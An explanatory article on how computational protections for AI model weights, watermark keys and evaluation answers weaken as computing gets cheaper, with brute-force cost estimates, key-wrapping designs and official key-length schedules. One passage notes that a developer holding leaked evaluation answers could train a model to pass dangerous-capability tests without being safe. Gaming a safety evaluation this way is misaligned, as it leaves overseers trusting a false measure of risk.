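# How fast computational protections for AI model weights, watermarks and evaluation secrets weaken as computing power grows

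## What is a computational security margin, and what does it protect in AI systems?

Encryption protects a file by making it impractical to read without the key. The computational security margin is the gap between the amount of computation the best known attack needs and the amount an attacker can perform. AI developers depend on such margins to protect model weights, the keys used to watermark machine-written text and, less directly, the answers to tests of what a model can do. The margin shrinks over time because computers get cheaper and mathematicians find faster attacks, while the encryption on an existing file stays the same. An attack that was once beyond everyone may later be feasible for attackers with enough money.

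### Secrets that nobody can compute, and secrets that cost too much

Some encryption cannot be broken by any amount of computation. The standard example is the one-time pad, in which the sender combines each character of a message with a random character from a key that is as long as the message and is never reused. If the message has five letters, an eavesdropper with an infinitely fast computer can try every key, but this only produces a list of every possible five-letter string. The list includes both APRIL and NEVER, and the ciphertext (the scrambled text) gives no evidence for one over the other. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1949 that the one-time pad is secure in this sense, and that any cipher this secure needs a key at least as long as the message.

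That requirement makes the pad nearly useless for a large file. The biggest models now have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes. The pad would take up another two terabytes, and the owner would have to guard it just as closely as the weights.

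Practical ciphers therefore use short keys. AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, takes keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits (at most 32 bytes). With a key this short, an attacker could in principle find the secret by trying every possibility. There are 2^128 possible 128-bit keys, and almost all of them turn the encrypted weights into noise, so an attacker who tried the right one would recognise a working model at once. But the attacker lacks the time and machinery to go through them all. Nobody has proved that AES has no faster attack. Cryptanalysis is the search for attacks that take less computation than trying every key, and confidence in AES rests on its long failure to find a practical one. Every figure for the strength of AES is therefore based on the best published attack.

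### Counting the cost in bits

A brute-force search tries every possible key until one works. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, so a machine that tests a billion keys a second can try them all in about 18 minutes, and on average it finds the right one in half that time. Each extra bit doubles the work. The same machine would need 2.3 years to try every 56-bit key and about 10^22 years to try every 128-bit key, several hundred billion times the age of the universe.

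The security level expresses numbers like these as exponents, which are easier to handle. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the encryption standards for federal agencies, gives a system a strength of S bits if breaking it should take roughly 2^S basic operations. The key length is only an upper limit on S. Triple DES, an older cipher, uses three 56-bit keys, or 168 bits in all, but NIST's draft guide *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) rates it at 112 bits because a known attack avoids most of the search.

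A "basic operation" is a loose unit. By NIST's account, the older definition referred only to operations "of some kind". NIST also acknowledges in the draft that, given advances in cryptanalysis and the prospect of quantum computers, a single number may no longer be a reliable way to compare algorithms of different types. For post-quantum cryptography, the public-key methods designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers, NIST instead uses five categories. An algorithm belongs to category 1 if breaking it takes at least as much computation as a brute-force search for an AES-128 key, and to category 5 if it takes at least as much as a search for an AES-256 key. Bits are still the most convenient common unit, but a difference of two or three bits between two unlike systems means very little.

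The security margin sets the security level against the attacker's means. If the attacker has n machines, each doing r operations a second, and runs them for t seconds, then

margin = S − log2(n × r × t)

One machine running a billion operations a second does about 2^55 of them in a year. That leaves a 128-bit key with a margin of 73 bits. The 40-bit key has a margin of minus 15 bits, and the attacker could break about 29,000 such keys in that year. A million machines would give the attacker another 20 bits and reduce the 128-bit key's margin to 53, so the search would still need about nine quadrillion times as much computing as they could do in a year. Because the scale is logarithmic, each doubling of the attacker's capacity removes one bit, and a thousandfold increase removes about ten.

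By this arithmetic, a defender should easily stay ahead of attackers, but only for copies the defender still holds. Moving from AES-128 to AES-256 adds 128 bits to the key and, according to NIST, reduces speed only slightly. An encrypted file stolen this year, however, stays encrypted under this year's key, and NIST advises organisations to assume that outsiders may have kept any ciphertext they obtained so they can decrypt it later. How much erosion matters therefore depends on the secret's shelf life, which is how long it must stay secret for the protection to have been worthwhile.

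### Two kinds of key, and why the weaker one counts

Symmetric encryption uses one secret key to both encrypt and decrypt. AES works this way and is fast enough for files of many terabytes. The drawback of symmetric encryption is that both ends need the same key, so someone has to transfer it safely between them.

Public-key encryption removes that difficulty. Each user has a pair of related keys and publishes one. Anyone can encrypt with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. In RSA, the best-known method, an attacker who could factor a very large number could work out the private key. Elliptic-curve methods rely on a different mathematical problem and use shorter keys. All public-key methods are far slower than AES and need longer keys for the same strength, because an attacker can try to work out the private key mathematically from the public one, which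 takes much less computation than brute force. The equivalents below are NIST's estimates for attacks by ordinary computers. A large enough quantum computer would break the RSA and elliptic-curve keys with relatively little effort.

| Security level (bits) | Symmetric cipher | RSA key (bits) | Elliptic-curve key (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or less | Triple DES with two distinct keys | 1,024 | 160–223 |
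| 112 | Triple DES with three distinct keys | 2,048 | 224–255 |
| 128 | AES-128 | 3,072 | 256–383 |
| 192 | AES-192 | 7,680 | 384–511 |
| 256 | AES-256 | 15,360 | 512 or more |

Doubling an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits adds only about 32 bits of security, whereas doubling an AES key from 128 to 256 bits adds 128.

Real systems combine the two kinds of encryption by key wrapping, which means encrypting one key under another. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how this works for a model that runs on somebody else's computers. The model's owner encrypts the weights with a symmetric data key and can then keep the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage. The data key is wrapped with a second key held in a key management service, a system that decrypts on request but never releases the keys it holds. To run the model, a program starts inside a secure enclave, a processor mode that keeps data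 encrypted in memory and hidden from the machine's owner. The program sends the service the wrapped data key, signed proof of exactly what code the enclave is running, and a fresh public key. The service checks the proof, unwraps the data key, encrypts it again under the enclave's public key and sends it back. Only then can the enclave decrypt the weights. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, which documents a system of this type, also puts the check on hardware and software before the release of the key.

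So there is more than one wrapped copy of the data key, and each gives an attacker another way to reach the same weights. An attacker will take the easiest. NIST's rule is that the weakest algorithm and key size in the chain generally determine the strength of the whole. In NIST's example, AES-128 wraps a 256-bit AES key, so the data gets 128 bits of protection even though AES-256 encrypts it.

The rule has a larger effect when public keys are involved. Suppose an owner encrypts the weights with AES-256 but sends the AES key across a network protected only by a 2,048-bit RSA key. Anyone who recorded that exchange and the encrypted file can attack RSA, which provides 112 bits of security, instead of AES. Against the million machines above, running for a year, the margin is then about 37 bits, rather than the 181 bits AES-256 would provide on its own. The margin also depends on how the key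 was generated. If the random number generator that produced a 256-bit key had only 40 bits of real unpredictability, the single machine from the earlier example would find the key in 18 minutes.

### What an attacker gains

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does, so a copy of them is a copy of the model. A thief can run it without having paid for the training, and can retrain it to remove the refusals and other safeguards its developer added. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider keeping the weights out of reach of even the owner's own staff from the start of training.

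However, encryption protects the weights only in storage and in transit. The enclave has to decrypt them for use because, according to the same paper, methods for computing on encrypted numbers are still too slow for large models. A thief may also get the weights without breaking the cipher, for instance through flawed inference code or compromised key administrators, both of which NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* leaves outside its protection.

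A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in generated text or images that the holder of a key can detect. Someone who obtains or works out the key can test edits until the signal disappears, then pass off machine-generated text as human-written. They can also add the signal to text the model didn't generate, making its developer appear responsible for it.

Evaluation answers are an evaluator's secret solutions to its test questions. A developer who obtains them can train a model to reproduce them, and the score then measures memorization instead of ability. If the test is meant to detect dangerous capabilities, a model trained on the answers that count as safe can pass without being safe.

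### What wears a margin down

Cheaper hardware, bigger budgets, better algorithms, new kinds of machine and implementation mistakes all reduce a margin. In the formula above, cheaper hardware and bigger budgets raise the number of operations an attacker can perform, while a better algorithm or a new kind of machine lowers S. An implementation mistake usually means that S was never as high as the owner thought.

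Cheaper hardware is the easiest to forecast, because the price of computation has a long record and tends to fall in small steps. If the price halves every two years, a key of fixed length loses half a bit of security a year, and its owner can plan for that decades ahead.

Attackers' budgets are partly predictable, because a given attacker's spending grows at some rate that can be extrapolated. But a richer attacker can suddenly appear. A government with a billion dollars can spend a million times as much as a hobbyist with a thousand, so the margin shrinks by about 20 bits as soon as the government becomes interested. The loss is limited because no attacker can spend more than a whole economy produces, and a margin of 50 or 60 bits can withstand a very large increase in spending.

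Better algorithms can weaken a protection gradually or suddenly. Researchers refine known attacks year by year, and these refinements form a rough trend. New ideas are unpredictable and can reduce security by far more. For example, a shortcut against Triple DES cuts its strength from the 168 bits of its key to 112 bits. At half a bit a year, cheaper hardware would take 112 years to remove the same 56 bits.

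A quantum computer would be the new kind of machine. Outsiders can follow progress towards building one, but RSA's security would still drop suddenly, because a quantum computer slightly too small to run the attack doesn't weaken the key at all.

Mistakes follow no trend. NIST warns that an implementation can accidentally leak information about its key, and says that people often do not follow NIST's rules for generating and handling keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk that showed that tools for building secure enclaves were downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have inserted malicious code into them. Such a flaw is present from the first day, but somebody can discover it suddenly, and the margin can then fall from 128 bits to zero without any change in the cost of computation.

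A forecast based on hardware prices and budgets is therefore closer to an upper limit on a key's life than to a best guess, unless hardware progress slows. NIST assigns each algorithm a projected security lifetime, but says that newly discovered weaknesses or unexpected gains in processing power may shorten it. In their December draft, Barker and Barker (2025) removed the time frames for which algorithms keep NIST's approval and referred readers to a separate document for them.

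## How much does a fixed secret key lose each year as hardware improves?

If the computation an attacker can afford grows at a steady rate, a fixed key loses the same number of bits every year. Suppose the attacker can afford C operations this year and C grows by a factor g each year. After y years the attacker can afford C × g^y operations, so

margin after y years = S − log2(C × g^y) = S − log2(C) − y × log2(g)

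The yearly loss is therefore log2(g). A key loses half a bit a year when g is about 1.41 (a doubling every two years), 1.3 bits when g is 2.5, and 2.3 bits when g is 5. C doesn't affect the yearly loss, so a key loses bits equally fast against a hobbyist and a government whose computing power grows at the same rate, although the government can break keys many bits longer from the start.

The formula counts only one year's work. An attacker who steals an encrypted file could start searching now and never stop, but the early years add little. If capacity grows by half each year, the total work through a given year is about three times that year's work, which is equivalent to only 1.6 bits of key length.

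### Growth rates for different attackers

For an attacker with a fixed budget, g is the growth in computing power per dollar. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Chip performance per dollar* that this growth was 49% a year for AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, a key loses 0.58 bits a year. Computing power per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as a new generation of NVIDIA chips came to dominate sales. A key may therefore lose a tenth of a bit in one year and a whole bit in the next.

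Hardware improved a little more slowly over a longer period. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fitted growth curves to 102 graphics processors (GPUs) released between 2007 and 2025. Performance per dollar grew 31.3% a year for 32-bit arithmetic and 40.8% for 16-bit arithmetic. Against an attacker with a constant budget, a fixed key would lose 0.39 bits of strength a year at the first rate and 0.49 at the second.

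Richer attackers' budgets may also grow. Buyers spent about $39 billion on AI chips in 2023 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars, according to Epoch AI's sales data. Because performance per dollar also improved, the computing power they bought rose about 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, a key would lose 1.8 bits a year. This rate suits a government that could take over a whole country's AI chips. For an attacker who controls one company's largest cluster, the growth of that cluster is a better guide.

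Computation used in the largest training runs can grow even faster, because developers can lengthen a run as well as enlarge the cluster. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demand of large AI models doubles every 6 to 10 months, equivalent to a key losing 1.2 to 2 bits a year. That rate applies only to an attacker who is willing to make each successive search longer.

The table applies these rates to the previous section's attacker with a million machines, against whom a 128-bit key had a margin of 53 bits. The 2.5-fold and fivefold rows are illustrations.

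| What grows | Growth per year | Bits lost per year | Years to use up 53 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU performance per dollar, 32-bit numbers (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 1.31× | 0.39 | 135 |
| GPU performance per dollar, 16-bit numbers (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 1.41× | 0.49 | 107 |
| AI chip performance per dollar (Epoch AI) | 1.49× | 0.58 | 92 |
| A cluster that grows 2.5-fold | 2.5× | 1.3 | 40 |
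| All AI chips bought in a year (calculated from Epoch AI) | 3.4× | 1.8 | 30 |
| Training runs that grow fivefold | 5× | 2.3 | 23 |

The last three rows can't hold for that long. Spending on AI chips rose about 2.2-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, it would pass $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, in about eight years. Growth in spending from the 2025 level can therefore weaken any key by at most about another nine bits. After that, an attacker would gain only from the falling price of computation. Long-range projections such as the Lenstra–Verheul model have to make assumptions about both spending and the price of computation.

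### Searching for DES keys in 1998 and 2026

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was the leading symmetric cipher for about two decades after 1977. Its 56-bit key is short enough that people have used several generations of machines to search for it. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, spent $250,000 on a machine built to crack DES. The machine had 1,856 custom chips and found a key in under 56 hours. Each chip held 24 search units, and each unit took 16 clock cycles to test a key (van Son, 2018, *Quantifying Shannon's Work Function for Cryptanalytic Attacks*).

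In *Renting the Cracking Machine with a Cost-and-Time Analysis* (July 2026), Curi Martínez and Ramele measured what the same search would cost on ordinary rented computers. They rented 37 eight-processor machines from Amazon at $0.34 an hour each and gave each machine its own range of keys to try in order. For every key, the machine decrypted one eight-byte block of a Spanish text and discarded the key if any byte was not a printable character. This eliminated 99.96% of wrong keys. The machine then scored the remaining keys by how closely the decrypted letters matched Spanish letter frequencies.

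The estimate for a full search of the key space is extrapolated from 15 trials. In each trial, the right key was planted at a known distance from the start of one machine's range. The ten shortest trials lasted about two minutes each, mostly spent starting and stopping the machines, and the search itself took at most about half a minute. In the longest trial, the machine searching that range reached the key after 15 billion attempts, in 87 minutes, and the whole fleet cost $18. The time grew almost exactly in proportion to the distance, so the extrapolation is fairly safe as long as Amazon would rent out enough machines at the same price.

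The fleet tested about 108 million keys a second. At that speed, trying every DES key would take 21 years and cost about $2.3 million. On average, an attacker would find the key halfway through, for $1.2 million. (The paper's abstract gives $1.2 million as the cost of a complete search, but according to the paper's own calculation it is the average cost.) With 140,000 machines instead of 37, the average search would take a day and cost about the same.

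Renting enough ordinary processors to find one DES key in 2026 costs nearly five times what the EFF paid in 1998 for a reusable machine. The rate of half a bit a year, which would make the search about 16,000 times cheaper over 28 years, applies only between machines of the same kind, and ordinary processors are badly suited to searching for keys. Van Son calls it a common error to judge a cipher by how long an office computer would take to break it.

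A graphics card is much better suited. Tezcan and Leander (2025), in *GPU Assisted Brute Force Cryptanalysis of GPRS, GSM, RFID, and TETRA*, list a speed of 2^33.94 DES keys a second for one RTX 4090, a gaming card that cost about $1,600 when it came out in 2022. It could try every DES key in 51 days. Matching that speed would take about 5,700 of the rented machines, at more than $1,900 an hour. The EFF's machine was faster than the card. Its 56-hour search was lucky, but at about 90 billion keys a second it needed only about four and a half days on average, while the card needs about 25. Multiplying price by average search time puts the card ahead by a factor of only about 28, or 4.8 bits in 24 years. Steady progress at half a bit a year would have given 12 bits. Most of the difference is probably because a general-purpose card is less efficient than a chip that does nothing but test keys.

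Code-breaking machines built from FPGAs, chips the buyer can rewire for a particular task, have also improved unevenly. COPACOBANA, a 2006 machine with 120 of them, cost about €10,000 and tested 65 billion DES keys a second. Tezcan (2021), in *Optimization of Advanced Encryption Standard on Graphics Processing Units*, compared it with a later version of its commercial successor, which was about ten times as fast but also cost about ten times as much, so a buyer got no more speed per euro. A key's effective strength can therefore differ by a few bits depending on which machines people have built.

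### Searching for an AES-128 key

Moving from DES to AES-128 adds 72 bits to the key. The table shows how many RTX 4090 cards it would take to try every key within a year, for ciphers with several key lengths. The figures come from Tezcan and Leander, except that the DES and AES rows are calculated from the speeds they list.

| Key length (bits) | Cipher | RTX 4090 cards needed |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | DES | 1 (in 51 days) |
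| 64 | KASUMI, as used in older mobile networks | 11 |
| 80 | TEA3, used in police and military radios | 1.36 million |
| 96 | SPECK-96, used in radio tags | 22 billion |
| 128 | AES-128 | 4 × 10^20 |

Tezcan and Leander warn that devices built today with SPECK-96 may not be secure around 2050. The bits-per-year rule gives a similar date. At 0.5 to 0.58 bits a year, 25 years of cheaper hardware would cut the number of cards needed from 22 billion to between one and four million, which a rich government could plausibly buy. After the same 25 years, a search for an AES-128 key would still need more than 10^16 cards.

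Large AI training runs are another yardstick, because they are among the biggest computations anyone performs. Even if every arithmetic operation could test an AES-128 key, a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, or about 2^89, would test only one in every 680 billion keys. A key trial actually takes far more than one operation. The RTX 4090 tests 2^34.64 AES keys a second, so each key takes about 1,560 clock cycles of one of its 16,384 cores. In that time the core could do about 3,100 additions and multiplications. By this conversion the training run is equivalent to about 2^77 key trials, and a full search would need about two quadrillion such runs.

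That conversion is probably generous to the attacker. AI chips owe much of their speed to matrix units, which multiply small blocks of numbers together. Each first-generation unit did 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, while an ordinary core does one. Using less precise numbers increases the speed further, since halving the number of bits usually doubles the number of operations. Neither helps much with AES. In Tezcan's description, a fast AES program spends each of its ten rounds on 16 table look-ups and 16 exclusive-or operations, which compare two numbers bit by bit. This gives the matrix units little to multiply, and the program can't round anything off because every bit has to be exact. The earlier GPU programs were slow mainly because different threads tried to read the same part of memory at once.

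Even the gains in ordinary cores don't carry over fully. By number of cores and clock speed, an RTX 4090 should be 9.2 times as fast as an older RTX 2070 Super. In Tezcan and Leander's figures, it is 8.9 times as fast for DES but only 4.6 times as fast for AES. So the growth rates measured on AI chips are more likely to be too high than too low for AES.

The Bitcoin network is a better example of what specialised chips can do. Miners compete to compute hashes, cryptographic calculations that each take roughly as much work as a key trial. In February 2026, *Bitcoin mining difficulty* (Cook, 2026) put the network's speed at around 10^21 hashes a second. *Mid-May 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026), a report by the investment firm VanEck, gives a 30-day average of 9.64 × 10^20. At that rate, the network computes about 2^94.6 hashes a year, nearly 200,000 times the number of key trials in the training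 run above. Mining chips can't test AES keys, but an equally large network of chips built to do so would take about 11 billion years to try every 128-bit key.

The margin against that network is 33 bits, which cheaper hardware would eliminate in about 58 years at Epoch AI's rate. But the margin can also grow. VanEck's figure is 13.2% below its November 2025 peak, so an attacker of this kind lost about 0.2 bits of capacity in six months. The number of mining machines people run depends on the price of bitcoin as well as the price of chips.

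AES-256 adds another 128 bits to every margin. According to the encyclopedia article *Brute-force attack*, a supercomputer that performs 10^17 operations a second would take 3.67 × 10^55 years to try every 256-bit key if each trial took 1,000 operations. No growth rate in the table makes a practical difference to AES-256 for ordinary computers, though quantum search would change the calculation.

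### The energy needed to try every key

Physics limits how far cheaper hardware can go. A computer that erases a bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This is the Landauer limit, and the encyclopedia article *Exhaustive key search* gives it as the physical argument that a 128-bit key is safe from brute force. At room temperature (300 kelvin) the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. If a machine erased just one bit for each key, 2^128 keys would take

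2^128 × 2.9 × 10^-21 joules ≈ 10^18 joules ≈ 270 terawatt-hours

That is the output of about 30 large nuclear reactors for a year. A large country could produce that much electricity, so the limit alone does not put AES-128 out of reach. For 2^256 keys, the figure is 3 × 10^56 joules, nearly three trillion times the energy the Sun will give off in its ten-billion-year life.

Testing a key on a real machine erases far more than one bit. An AES-128 encryption uses about 160 exclusive-or operations on 32-bit numbers, and if each result overwrites an old number, the machine erases about 5,000 bits per key. The minimum energy needed to try every AES-128 key then rises to about 1.4 million terawatt-hours, more than 40 times the world's annual electricity use.

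Existing hardware uses far more energy than the one-bit minimum. *An Economic Model for Quantum Key-Recovery Attacks against Ideal Ciphers* (2020) gives the example of an FPGA that tests 350 million AES-128 keys a second on 6.6 watts, or about 2 × 10^-8 joules per key. Tezcan's GPU program uses about 3 × 10^-8 joules to encrypt one block, which is 10^13 times the minimum. At the GPU's efficiency, trying every AES-128 key would take as much energy as the Sun emits in nearly eight hours. At the paper's electricity price of 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, an average search with the FPGA would cost about $7 × 10^22, several hundred million times the world's annual economic output.

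These figures also imply a limit on how long the hardware trend can continue. If a trial has to erase 5,000 bits, chips that work the way today's do can become at most about 2^30 times as efficient as that FPGA, a gain of 30 bits. At half a bit a year, they would reach that limit in about 60 years. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is lower in a colder machine, but cooling the machine takes energy too. In theory, a computer could avoid the limit by never erasing anything, but nobody has built one that could run a search on this scale.

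### Keys made from passwords

All of this assumes a key chosen at random. People often use a password instead, and a program turns it into a key of the right length. An attacker can then try passwords, running each through the same program, instead of trying all 2^128 possible keys. Eight random lowercase letters allow about 209 billion combinations, so a 128-bit key made from them has less than 38 bits of security. Matching a random 128-bit key would take 28 random lowercase letters. Passwords people make up are usually weaker still, because an attacker tries common words and patterns first.

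Designers partly make up for this by making the conversion slow. WPA2, a security standard for Wi-Fi, puts each password through thousands of hashing steps, and every doubling of the number of steps adds one bit to the work of guessing it. *Efficient High-Speed WPA2 Brute Force Attacks using Scalable Low-Cost FPGA Clustering* (2016) measured about 52,000 guesses a second on one cheap graphics card. That card could try every eight-letter lowercase password in 46 days. If performance per dollar grew by 31.3% a year, the long-run rate for 32-bit arithmetic, hardware bought for the same money a decade later could finish the search in about three days. That loss of about 4 bits would matter little for AES-128, but it matters for a password this weak.

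If an administrator keeps a backup of the decryption key for a model's weights in a passphrase-protected file, a thief who copies that file and the encrypted weights only has to guess the passphrase.

### Attacks on many keys at once

An attacker who needs only one key, no matter whose, can search for many at once. Suppose a service encrypts the same known block of text, such as a standard file header, under a different AES-128 key for each of 2^40 customers. The attacker collects the encrypted blocks in a table, which takes up less than 20 terabytes. They then encrypt the known block under one trial key after another and look up each result. Each encryption tests a key against about a trillion targets, so the attacker can expect the first match after about 2^88 trials instead of 2^128.

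Forty bits is more than falling hardware prices would remove in 69 years at Epoch AI's rate. The remaining 2^88 trials would take 370 million RTX 4090s a year, but a network of AES chips as fast as Bitcoin's could do them in about four days. Tezcan discusses a related attack on AES-128 that combines many targets with large stored tables and needs about 2^80 AES operations. In 2012 Biryukov and Großschädl concluded that an organisation with a trillion dollars could build a machine that would carry out this attack in a month. Tezcan calculated that by 2021 the graphics cards for the job would cost $33 billion. That is a fall of about 5 bits in nine years, close to the usual rate, although his figure covers only the cards and theirs covered designing and building the whole machine.

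The attacker saves work only if one calculation can test all the targets. If the service mixes a different random value into each customer's block before encrypting it, the attacker has to do a separate encryption for every customer and gains nothing. The attack also doesn't help someone who wants one particular file, such as the weights of a single model encrypted under one random key, because they still have 2^128 possible keys to search.

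## How are key-length projections made, and how well have they held up?

Choosing a key length requires an estimate of how many bits of security a key loses each year, a key length that was sufficient against the attackers of a known year, and some allowance for attacks nobody has thought of yet. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Lenstra and Verheul, 2001) combined these into a model and stated every assumption as a number that readers can change.

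### The formula for symmetric keys

Lenstra and Verheul started from DES, the 56-bit cipher described in the previous section. DES came out in 1977 with a review due every five years, so they assumed it was strong enough for commercial secrets until 1982. They thought it could be broken even then. A $50 million machine designed in 1980 would have found a key in two days, and they considered that well within the reach of certain organisations.

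They then assumed that computing power per dollar would double every 18 months, which costs a key two-thirds of a bit a year. They also assumed that attackers' budgets would double every ten years, as the US economy had before adjusting for inflation, which costs another tenth of a bit. To be as safe in a later year as DES was in 1982, a key therefore needs

length in bits = 56 + (year − 1982) × (2/3 + 1/10) = 56 + 23 × (year − 1982) / 30

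The formula gives 89.7 bits for 2026, which the paper's table rounds up to 90. The formula also reproduces the table's 70 bits for 2000, 78 for 2010 and 109 for 2050. Solving it for the year shows that an 80-bit key meets the standard until 2013, a 112-bit key until 2055 and a 128-bit key until 2075.

A key can go unbroken for years after it stops meeting the standard. DES passed that point in 1982, but no public search found a DES key until 1997, when one run over the Internet succeeded after about four months.

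Changing the assumptions has a fairly small effect on the projected key length. Someone who was willing to trust DES until 1995 needs only 80 bits in 2026. If attackers' budgets don't grow, the answer is 86 bits, the same figure that Giry's *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (2020) lists for Lenstra's 2004 update. An 18-month doubling means growth of 59% a year, faster than the 31% to 41% in the long GPU record. Using those slower rates from 2007 onwards gives 85 to 87 bits. All of these results are well below the 128 bits of the shortest AES key.

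### The allowance for better attacks on public keys

Lenstra and Verheul made no allowance for faster attacks on symmetric ciphers, because they reasoned that people would stop using a cipher if someone found one. Abandoning the cipher wouldn't protect files that had already been stolen, however.

RSA needed a different projection because factoring methods had improved steadily since the early 1970s. Over 25 years, better algorithms had sped up factoring about as much as better hardware had. Lenstra and Verheul therefore assumed that better algorithms would halve the work of factoring every 18 months, on top of the gains from hardware and budgets. Under these assumptions, an RSA key loses about 1.43 bits of security a year (2/3 from hardware, 2/3 from algorithms and 1/10 from budgets), nearly twice as much as a symmetric key.

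The RSA projection starts from a 512-bit number that researchers factored in 1999 with less than 10,000 MIPS-years of computing. (A MIPS-year is a year's work by a machine running about a million instructions a second.) From there, the model gives a key length of 2,236 bits for RSA in 2026. Starting from a 1988 or 1994 factorization instead hardly changed the projected key lengths, which suggests that the assumed rate fitted the years before 1999.

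Attacks on elliptic curves had shown no such trend to extrapolate. The best general attack dated from 1978, and later work had only spread it over many processors and made it slightly faster. Lenstra and Verheul therefore gave two estimates of the key length needed each year, one assuming no further progress and the other assuming progress as fast as that against RSA. For 2026 the estimates are 170 and 205 bits, and they let readers choose a value in between.

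### Why official recommendations move in steps

The formula raises the required key length a little every year, but agencies change their required lengths rarely and by large amounts, because they have to choose among ciphers people already use and allow time to replace the old ones. There is also no exact length at which a key becomes unsafe. *ECRYPT2 Yearly Report on Algorithms and Keysizes (2008-2009)*, a European guide (Smart, Babbage and colleagues, 2009), sets out several levels of security, to suit the value of the data and how long it needs protection, rather than a single "magic 'threshold'" between secure and insecure keys.

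NIST's schedule agrees with the formula for 80-bit security but not for 112-bit. The schedule, as copied in the blog post *NIST Security Strength Time Frames* (2012), bars new encryption with 80-bit security from 2014, within a year of the formula's date. It ends the use of 112-bit security after 2030, about 25 years earlier than the formula would.

The date is most likely early because 112 bits is the strength NIST assigns to two older systems, Triple DES and 2,048-bit RSA, rather than a design target, and because users of Triple DES could easily move to AES-128. The extra 16 bits also matter for information that must stay secret for a long time. Against a key-search network as fast as Bitcoin's, cheaper hardware would use up a 112-bit key's margin in about 30 years, compared with 58 years for a 128-bit key.

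NIST has since split the 2030 deadline in a draft of *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024). Ciphers and hash functions still move to 128 bits on 1 January 2031, and Triple DES was already disallowed for new encryption in 2024. But 112-bit public keys become "deprecated" after 2030, so people may keep using them if they accept some risk. NIST saw no imminent danger to these keys and wanted to spare users from moving to longer RSA keys just before moving again to post-quantum methods.

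AES-128 has no end date because Barker and Roginsky expect all three AES key lengths to remain secure for the foreseeable future, even against quantum computers. But NIST proposes to disallow RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2035, including those at the 128-bit level, because of quantum computers, according to slides by NIST's Regenscheid (2026).

Even a full NIST ban on an encryption method applies only to new encryption. People may still decrypt old files, since stopping them wouldn't protect ciphertext an attacker already has. Barker and Roginsky advise replacing or revoking the exposed secrets, which works for a password but not for model weights.

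Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) also raises its security level in steps. Its 2015 guideline aimed for 100 bits, according to the GnuPG wiki's *BSI Guidelines*. The change history in BSI's *Kryptographische Verfahren* (2023) shows that the 2017 edition set 120 bits for the period after 2022 and lengthened the recommended RSA keys to match. According to a comparison by BIT, the Swiss federal IT office, BSI accepted 2,000-bit RSA keys until 2023 and has recommended at least 3,000 bits since. BSI writes mainly for developers planning new systems, who can adopt longer keys more easily than the owners of old systems.

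The US National Security Agency (NSA) sets the highest level. Giry lists its 2016 requirements as 256-bit symmetric keys and 3,072-bit RSA. The NSA's CNSA 2.0 suite, announced in 2022, keeps AES-256 and replaces RSA with post-quantum methods. These rules protect national security systems, some of which hold information that must stay secret for decades.

| Source | Symmetric level (bits) | RSA key (bits) |
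|---|---|---|
| Lenstra and Verheul's formula for 2026 | 90 | 2,236 |
| Lenstra's 2004 update for 2026 (Giry) | 86 | 1,569 |
| NIST, until the end of 2030 | 112 | 2,048 |
| NIST draft, from 2031 | 128 | 2,048 deprecated; 3,072 accepted |
| BSI, since 2024 | 120 (in practice AES-128) | 3,000 |
| NSA, 2016 suite | 256 | 3,072 |

### Converting an RSA length into symmetric bits

The strength of an RSA key depends on how much work it takes to factor its number. The fastest known method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers is the number field sieve. To factor a number n, it takes roughly this many steps:

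L(n) = exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

The formula leaves out a correction that shrinks as n grows. It works well for comparing two numbers of similar size, but it overstates the work of factoring either one. For the 512-bit number factored in 1999, it gives 2 × 10^19 steps, while Lenstra and Verheul put the actual work at under 3 × 10^17 operations. A conversion therefore needs a reference number whose difficulty is already known, and the result for RSA-2048 depends on which one is used.

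| Reference point | Strength of RSA-2048 (bits) |
|---|---|
| None: every step in the formula counts as one operation | 117 |
| 512-bit number factored in 1999, compared with DES by equipment cost | 115 |
| RSA-1024 set equal to 80 bits (NIST's formula) | 110 |
| 768-bit number factored in 2009, counted in instructions | 107 |
| 512-bit number factored in 1999, compared with DES by computation | 103 |

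The 103-bit and 115-bit figures both follow from Lenstra and Verheul's rules. L(n) implies that a 2,048-bit number is about 2^53 times as hard to factor as a 512-bit one. Factoring the 512-bit number took about a fiftieth of the computation of a 56-bit DES search, or 5.6 bits less, which gives 56 − 5.6 + 53, or about 103 bits. The 115-bit figure also accounts for the price of hardware. A DES search can run on cheap special-purpose chips, while the number field sieve needs general-purpose computers with plenty of memory. Lenstra and Verheul estimated that the same computation costs 2,600 times as much on PCs, assuming $100 for a stripped-down PC. That adds about 11.3 bits, though they advised taking the factor with "a large grain of salt".

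The formula in NIST's guidance for testing cryptographic products includes a constant that makes RSA-1024 equal to 80 bits of security. The formula then gives 110 bits for RSA-2048 and 132 for RSA-3072, close to the 112 and 128 in NIST's table of standard levels.

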